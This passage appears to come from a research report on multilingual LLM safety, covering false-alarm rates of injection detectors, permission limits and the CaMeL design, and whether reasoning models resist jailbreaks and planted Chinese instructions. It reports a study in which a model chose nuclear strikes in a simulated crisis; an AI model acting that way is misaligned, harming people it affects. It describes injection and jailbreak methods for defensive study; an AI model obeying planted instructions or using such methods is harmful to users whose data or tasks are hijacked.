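If the translator is a language model, an attacker can target it too. Google Translate has at times answered a question instead of translating it, and a planted instruction might similarly cause a translator to leave out the suspicious sentence. Checking both the original and the translation reduces this risk, but blocking a message when either check flags it also blocks more harmless messages.

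### Most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

Suppose a service receives a million messages in Chinese, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, or 10,890 in total, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = a × p ÷ [a × p + f × (1 − p)]

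Here a is the share of attacks the detector catches, f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all messages that are attacks. Attacks are usually much rarer in real use than in test sets, so a detector that looks precise in a paper can produce mostly false alarms in practice. The table applies the error rates of two tested filters to the same million messages, assuming the filters perform as well on these messages as they did in testing.

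| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| Shan and colleagues | 97% | about 0.6% | about 7,200 | 14% |
| Muhtadi and Tazwar | 89% | about 11% | about 115,000 | 0.8% |

A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1% of legitimate queries, but these could well be most of the queries it flags. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn about this problem but misstate it, writing that such a rate would flag most legitimate queries.

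A low share of real alarms is easier to accept if the service only asks users to rephrase their messages, which is a small nuisance. If the service in the example closed an account after every alarm, it would punish about eleven innocent users for each attacker. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about 0.09% of harmless messages.

Small error rates also add up for agents. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless web pages and an agent reads 50 of them during a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if the errors are independent. A developer who stops the agent at every alarm would interrupt many ordinary tasks.

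### Limiting what an agent can do

The software around an agent can prevent much of the damage without recognising the attack at all. For attacks that need the agent to act, this adds another factor to the formula for a successful injection:

chance of damage = chance that the filter misses it × chance that the model obeys what gets through × chance that the software permits the action

In the invented example near the start of the report, attacks succeeded 3% of the time in English and 8% in Chinese. If the software blocked nine in ten of the actions that the model attempted for the attackers, only 0.3% of attacks in English and 0.8% in Chinese would do damage. If it blocked all of those actions, attacks would do no damage in either language.

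Developers can also defend against injected instructions by removing some of an agent's permissions after it reads untrusted text. Once an agent has opened an outside web page, it could still summarise the page but could not send email, spend money or change files for the rest of the task. The rule depends on where the text came from, which the software can record, so an instruction in Chinese has no advantage over one in English. Developers have to choose the permissions carefully, because even a web search can leak a passport number if the agent includes it in the search terms. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as reading an invoice and then paying it.

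For tasks like that, the software can ask the user to confirm the payment. It should show the recipient and the amount from the pending action itself, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may describe the action misleadingly. But a user who doesn't read Chinese may be unable to check the name of a Chinese company or the text of an outgoing message. People may also start approving requests without reading them if the software asks too often.

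Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) go further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents a system called CaMeL. It separates commands from data by using two models and an ordinary program that controls them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Anna the report she requested in her last email:

1. The first model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts the name of the report, finds the file and sends it to Anna.
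2. The second model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. The controlling program carries out the steps and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before sending the file, it checks the action against security rules, such as whether Anna is allowed to receive that file.

If the email contains a hidden instruction in Chinese to forward all files to a stranger, that instruction can't add a step, because the first model never reads it. The agent therefore keeps commands separate from data much as a database does, which a language model can't do by itself. The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong file name, so the security rules are necessary. Somebody has to write those rules, and may make them too loose or too strict. The design also works poorly for requests like "do whatever this email asks",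 because the first model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email says.

These limits control actions, so they do little against an attack that only changes what the model writes. A planted sentence could make an assistant leave a safety problem out of a summary or praise a bad product. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL isn't meant to prevent this kind of attack. The limits would also do little to protect the paper-reviewing system that Theocharopoulos and colleagues imagined, because an injection would only need to change the score the model is supposed to give. An injection detector might not help with search results either, because inserted query words can raise a passage's rating without containing any instruction.

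A person can check a summary against the original, but someone who asked for an English summary because they can't read Chinese would need another translation to do so. Limiting the model's permissions doesn't stop a user from getting dangerous information by asking in Chinese, because the answer itself can cause harm. Preventing that still depends on the model's refusals and on filters that work in Chinese.

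## Whether reasoning models process such input more deeply

Some of the models in the earlier tests, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps might let a model process a disguised or foreign-language prompt more deeply. That could make the model safer, but it could also make it easier to attack, by letting it understand disguised prompts that an ordinary model could not.

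Neither claim holds in general. Reasoning helps against some attacks and makes others work better, and few of the tests involve Chinese.

### Three meanings of "more deeply"

A reasoning model might write more text about a prompt, understand more of its meaning, or check it against the rules the model is supposed to follow. It can do one of these without the others.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on three kinds of safety example: refusals alone, reasons alone, or both. Adding a generic cue to think step by step before every test prompt had small, mixed effects on refusals. With or without the cue, models trained on reasons alone answered many more harmless questions that sound dangerous than the other models did. The content of the safety examples evidently mattered more than whether the model was prompted to reason first.

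A model can also work out what a text means and then fail to act on that meaning, as GPT-5.5 did when it correctly explained a disguised Chinese curse but labelled it harmless.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a user who disguised a request with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message letter by letter, noticed that the user wanted to avoid the police, considered the company's policy and refused. OpenAI picked this example as an illustration, so it shows that a model can do this but not how often it does.

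The model had to work out what the request meant to make that refusal an informed one, but it would have needed the same understanding to give effective help with a harmful task. As with planted instructions, a model that understands more disguised requests can become more dangerous unless it also complies with a smaller share of them.

Translated attacks provide some evidence that poor understanding can protect a model. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translating adversarial prompts into Bengali raised refusal rates by 27.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. A grading model judged that 99.7% of the translated prompts kept their intent, so the increase more likely came from the models' difficulty with long role-plays outside English than from a change in intent. A model that followed such role-plays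 better might lose this protection.

Working out what a planted instruction means helps even less, because the request may be harmless in itself. A longer reasoning trace helps only if the model uses it to check who gave the instruction.

### Longer traces and planted instructions

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether longer reasoning makes open models harder to attack. Other researchers had already found this effect in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Wu and colleagues used twelve models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and varied the length of the reasoning trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and made it answer. If it finished early, they prompted it to continue.

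In the injection test, each prompt contained a main task, some data and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in the system prompt also rose, from around 60% to 80%. Reasoning length made little difference for plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

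The researchers think longer reasoning helped because their injection prompts explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the model had more chance to notice and apply this rule. Harmful requests are more ambiguous. Their explanation fits the idea that checking matters more than length, and a product without such a rule in its prompt may gain less. The method could also account for part of the improvement, since a model interrupted after 100 tokens may not have finished working out what its task is. The hidden instructions were unrelated to the task rather than malicious, and the experiment did not compare languages.

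These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning trace for the forbidden material, they found that longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For one 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, resistance to injection fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' resistance fell by 20% to 40%.

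They give a simple mathematical reason. If each token of a trace has at least a chance p of being forbidden material, whatever came before it, then for a trace of L tokens:

chance that forbidden material appears somewhere ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is at least 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. The formula assumes that the risk per token never falls below p, so it doesn't apply to a model that decides early to refuse and then stops discussing the details.

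How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking dangerous instructions can take them from a visible reasoning trace even if the final answer is a refusal, but someone who plants a command to send a file gains nothing if the trace only discusses the command. Hiding the trace removes some of the danger, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it. They also note that some models can call tools while they are still reasoning, so the file may be sent before the final answer.

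### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron with Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 35 probes, each a set of attack prompts of one type. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the ordinary models.

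| Type of attack | Probes | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Odd text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

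The reasoning models' small overall advantage depends on how the types are weighted. If each of the seven types counts equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%. The published average gives more weight to types with many probes, and nearly half of the probes are variants of one role-play jailbreak. Neither weighting reflects how often real attackers use each method, so the table is more informative than either average.

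The largest difference was between the DeepSeek models, where the automated search succeeded 81.5% of the time against the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and only 3.7% against DeepSeek-V3. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with a success rate of 25.9% against the reasoning version and 48.1% against the other. All six success rates for this attack are multiples of one twenty-seventh, so each may come from as few as 27 answers.

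Krishna and colleagues tested prompt injections that tried to override the system prompt or other instructions, but they did not test Chinese separately. The reasoning models from the Qwen and Llama families each did 14 points better than the ordinary models they were paired with, while the two DeepSeek models were about equal. The paired models also differ in other ways. Nemotron, the Llama reasoning model, is smaller than its partner, and Qwen's ordinary model is specialized for programming. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from other parts of the models' training.

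### Grok with and without reasoning

The Grok results provide a closer comparison because they cover two versions of Grok, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning form. They come from the ten-language study in which Zhang and colleagues separated the causes of harmful answers. The researchers tested both versions at four levels of randomness, which gave eight configurations of each form.

| Grok configurations | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Bengali | Difference in points |
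|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 22.0% | 12.3% | 9.7 |
| Eight without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 |
| Eight with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 |

The rows are slightly inconsistent. If the two groups gave equal numbers of answers, the first two rows imply 8.6% and 5.8% for the reasoning configurations, but the published figures are 10.0% and 6.8%. Either way, the reasoning configurations were much safer. By the published figures, they gave 72% fewer harmful answers in English and 64% fewer in Bengali.

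The language gap was also smaller with reasoning, even after allowing for the lower rates. With all requests pooled, the difference between English and Bengali on the scale inside σ in the study's formula fell from about 0.86 to 0.42, though English was still less safe.

The reasoning itself may not have caused the improvement, because xAI, which makes Grok, may have given the two versions different safety training. The paper shows Grok's results for Chinese only in charts. Still, the improvement is good evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models less safe, at least for plain harmful requests.

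### DeepSeek in Chinese and English

Results from two DeepSeek models seem to suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built 3,100 test cases from a Chinese government standard for AI services and ran them in both languages. The table gives the share of harmful answers from DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model.

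| Subject | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringing people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The paper's introduction lists R1's attack success rate as 30.4% higher than V3's, while its results section gives 31.25%. The table supports the second figure, which is a difference in percentage points. R1 gave harmful answers 2.4 times as often as V3 in Chinese and 4.8 times as often in English.

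The paper's other headline figure, an average gap of 21.7% between the languages, is also in percentage points. English was the less safe language, by 3.6 points for V3 and 39.8 for R1. The paper states that English was worse in every category for both models, but V3 did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct.

Ying and colleagues blame R1's visible reasoning for its higher rates. Their experiment can't establish this, because R1 was also trained differently from V3, and they did not compare R1 with and without its reasoning trace. If the graders counted harmful material in the trace as part of the answer, R1 would look worse for the reason Wu and colleagues describe. That wouldn't by itself explain why R1's increase was so much larger in English. DeepSeek may have given R1 more safety training in Chinese, but Ying and colleagues didn't test that either.

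The results also depend on what counts as harmful. The category on socialist values includes content that the Chinese government considers subversive, some of which might be ordinary political discussion elsewhere. A company that has to follow the standard in China might well concentrate on Chinese prompts. But R1's highest rate in English was for commercial misconduct, so politics can't be the only explanation.

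In the smaller study by Huang and colleagues, R1 gave harmful answers to plain questions more often in Chinese than in English, so it is not always less safe in English. Which language is less safe apparently depends on what R1 is asked.

When jailbreaks were added, the earlier result reversed, and R1, the reasoning model, usually resisted attacks better than V3. V3's attack success rate reached 95% to 100% in many categories, while R1's was typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. The paper concludes that reasoning models remain riskier under jailbreaks, but its DeepSeek results contradict this. QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, did have higher rates than the other Chinese models tested.

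### Recognising risky content and refusing it

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared the same two models on CHiSafetyBench, a test entirely in Chinese that draws on the same government standard. One part uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a model can recognise risky content. Another records whether the model refuses to answer risky questions.

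| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised | 84.17% | 71.41% |
| Risky questions refused | 59.83% | 67.60% |
| Harmful answers | 0.43% | 0% |

R1 was worse at recognising risky content but refused more often, which suggests that recognition does not automatically lead to refusal. (The paper's text gives R1's recognition score as 71.14%, probably with two digits swapped by mistake.)

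R1's recognition score may be low partly because the test treated some of its refusals as failures of understanding. In one of the paper's examples, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 gave a safe reply instead of choosing an option, while V3 chose a wrong one. A multiple-choice test would presumably mark both as incorrect. R1's score fell most on violations of values, from 92.0% to 64.9%, and it also refused more often than V3 on this subject (94.0% compared with 86.5%).

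The harmful-answer rates are almost zero, and V3's 0.43% probably represents just two answers. Ying and colleagues found R1 less safe than V3 in Chinese, at 22.5% compared with 9.3%. The choice of questions and grading decides whether the reasoning model looks safer, even when the models, language and government standard are the same.

### A safe trace can precede a harmful answer

A model may also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning trace but then give harmful help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, using the 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had translated. In Chinese, a safe trace preceded a harmful answer for 2.5% of the requests to Qwen and 3.2% of those to Gemma. In English, the figures were about 0.3% and 1.9%. On a second set of Chinese requests, this never happened with Qwen and happened for 0.4% of requests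 with Gemma.

In Chinese, Qwen gave 29 harmful answers and Gemma gave 21. If the labels come from the same runs, about 8 of Qwen's and 10 of Gemma's followed a safe trace, which would mean that most of Qwen's failures began in the trace.

The researchers also tried giving the models better reasoning. They replaced each model's trace for a translated request with the one it had written for the English original, then let it answer in the other language. In Chinese, harmful answers rose from 9.2% to 10.5% for Qwen, a difference of four requests, and fell from 6.7% to 6.0% for Gemma, a difference of two.

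The paper concludes that the quality of the reasoning can't explain the models' weaknesses outside English, and that the models make too little use of the reasoning trace when they write the answer. Qwen's Chinese results offer little support for this, because Qwen gave harmful answers more often in English (11.7% of requests) than in Chinese, so it had no shortfall in Chinese for an English trace to correct. The argument is stronger for Bengali, where Qwen did worse than in English and the English traces still didn't help.

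The researchers also tested whether anything inside the models connects the trace to the answer. They ran the same harmful requests with reasoning on and off and identified internal units that were especially influential only when reasoning was on. Disabling these units raised Gemma's average rate of harmful answers across the languages from 7.9% to 51.8%, compared with 9.4% when the same number of random units were disabled. The units matter for safety, but disabling them might damage refusals in ways unrelated to the trace.

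Zhang and colleagues then trained only those units, rewarding the models whenever the answer took the same position as the trace, whether or not that position was safe. Harmful answers in Chinese fell to just under 1% for both models, or 3 of the 315 requests. Fixing the mismatches alone could not have reduced them this much, since about 21 of Qwen's 29 harmful answers had followed an unsafe trace. The training must also have made the traces safer or made the models more inclined to refuse. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.4% to 6.4%, whereas training random units raised them to 52%.

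### Which language the trace is in

A model's reasoning trace isn't always in the language of the prompt. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemini on logic puzzles and exam questions. When the prompt was in English or Chinese, the trace mostly stayed in that language. When it was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, the models often switched to English or Chinese partway through, but usually returned to the user's language for the answer.

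Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern when they told eight open models to think in the language of the question. For Chinese questions, between 67% and 92% of each model's trace was in Chinese, but for Bengali questions, no model's trace was more than 20% Bengali. A medical model in *HealMed* (2026) wrote all 15 of its traces for Chinese questions mainly in Chinese, but all seven for Thai questions mainly in English.

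Other models reason in English more often. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a multilingual maths test in which most models reasoned mainly in English, whatever the language of the question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English 91% to 99% of the time, while some Qwen3 models partly used Chinese. A Chinese prompt may therefore produce a Chinese reasoning trace in one model and an English one in another.

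Wang and colleagues suggest that models mix languages because their training mainly rewards the final answer. A model earns the same reward for a correct answer whichever language it reasons in, so it can drift towards the languages it handles best. Harder problems led to more mixing. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, also led to more mixing, perhaps because that output was mostly in English and Chinese.

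Developers can discourage reasoning models from mixing languages by rewarding them for using one language consistently. DeepSeek did this with R1 and reported some loss of performance. MAI-Thinking-1 and Mistral's Magistral use similar rewards, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026).

Forcing the reasoning trace into the user's language lowers accuracy much less in Chinese than in a low-resource language. Zhao and colleagues did this by starting the trace with a sentence in the desired language. For Qwen3-14B, the Chinese share of the trace rose from 67% to 90%, and accuracy fell only from 71% to 70%. In Swahili, the share rose from 2% to 96%, and accuracy fell from 48% to 24%.

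An English reasoning trace might help a model apply safety training that was mostly in English, but it might also lose some of the prompt's meaning. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) warns that models reasoning in English about Korean prompts often mistranslate them, especially when the meaning depends on culture, and that the errors build up as the model loses track of the original wording. Disguised Chinese seems vulnerable to the same problem. A model that translates a pun literally at the start of its trace could then analyse the wrong request for thousands of tokens.

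One experiment shows that changing only the language of the reasoning can change a decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested a Sonnet model in a simulated military crisis. The model launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37% when told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt. Translating only the prompt lowered the rate to 80%, a drop that could be due to chance. However, the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40%, so the wording of such instructions matters too. A war game is also a different task from refusing a request, and in the ACTR experiment swapping the traces made little difference.

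To train o1, OpenAI first showed a model the relevant safety rules and had it write reasoning traces that referred to them. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the results, so that the model learned to recall the rules by itself. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules. The resulting model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. The announcement names no languages, however, so it doesn't show whether a model recalls the rules as reliably when it reads or reasons in Chinese.

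### Planted Chinese instructions with reasoning on and off

No published test appears to have planted Chinese instructions in documents or tool results and compared the same model with reasoning on and off. Wu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning but not the language. The ACTR researchers ran models in both modes on Chinese text, but they used harmful requests rather than planted instructions, and the purpose was to find internal units, not to compare attack success rates. The joint government test of agents planted instructions in Chinese but did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

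A direct test would need a model with a reasoning switch, such as Qwen3, and the same planted instructions in both languages. The quantity of interest is how much more reasoning helps in Chinese than in English:

extra benefit in Chinese = (success rate with reasoning off − success rate with reasoning on, in Chinese) − (the same difference in English)

Suppose reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 20% in Chinese and from 20% to 5% in English. It would help in both languages, but by 5 points less in Chinese, so the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 15. Testing only in Chinese would show the improvement but not the wider gap.

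The testers would also have to record any tool calls the model makes during its reasoning, since it can send out a file and then give a harmless final answer. They should run the test with and without a system prompt rule against obeying instructions in documents. If reasoning helps only when the rule is present, the benefit comes from checking the text against the rule, and longer reasoning without one would do little to protect an agent that reads Chinese web pages.
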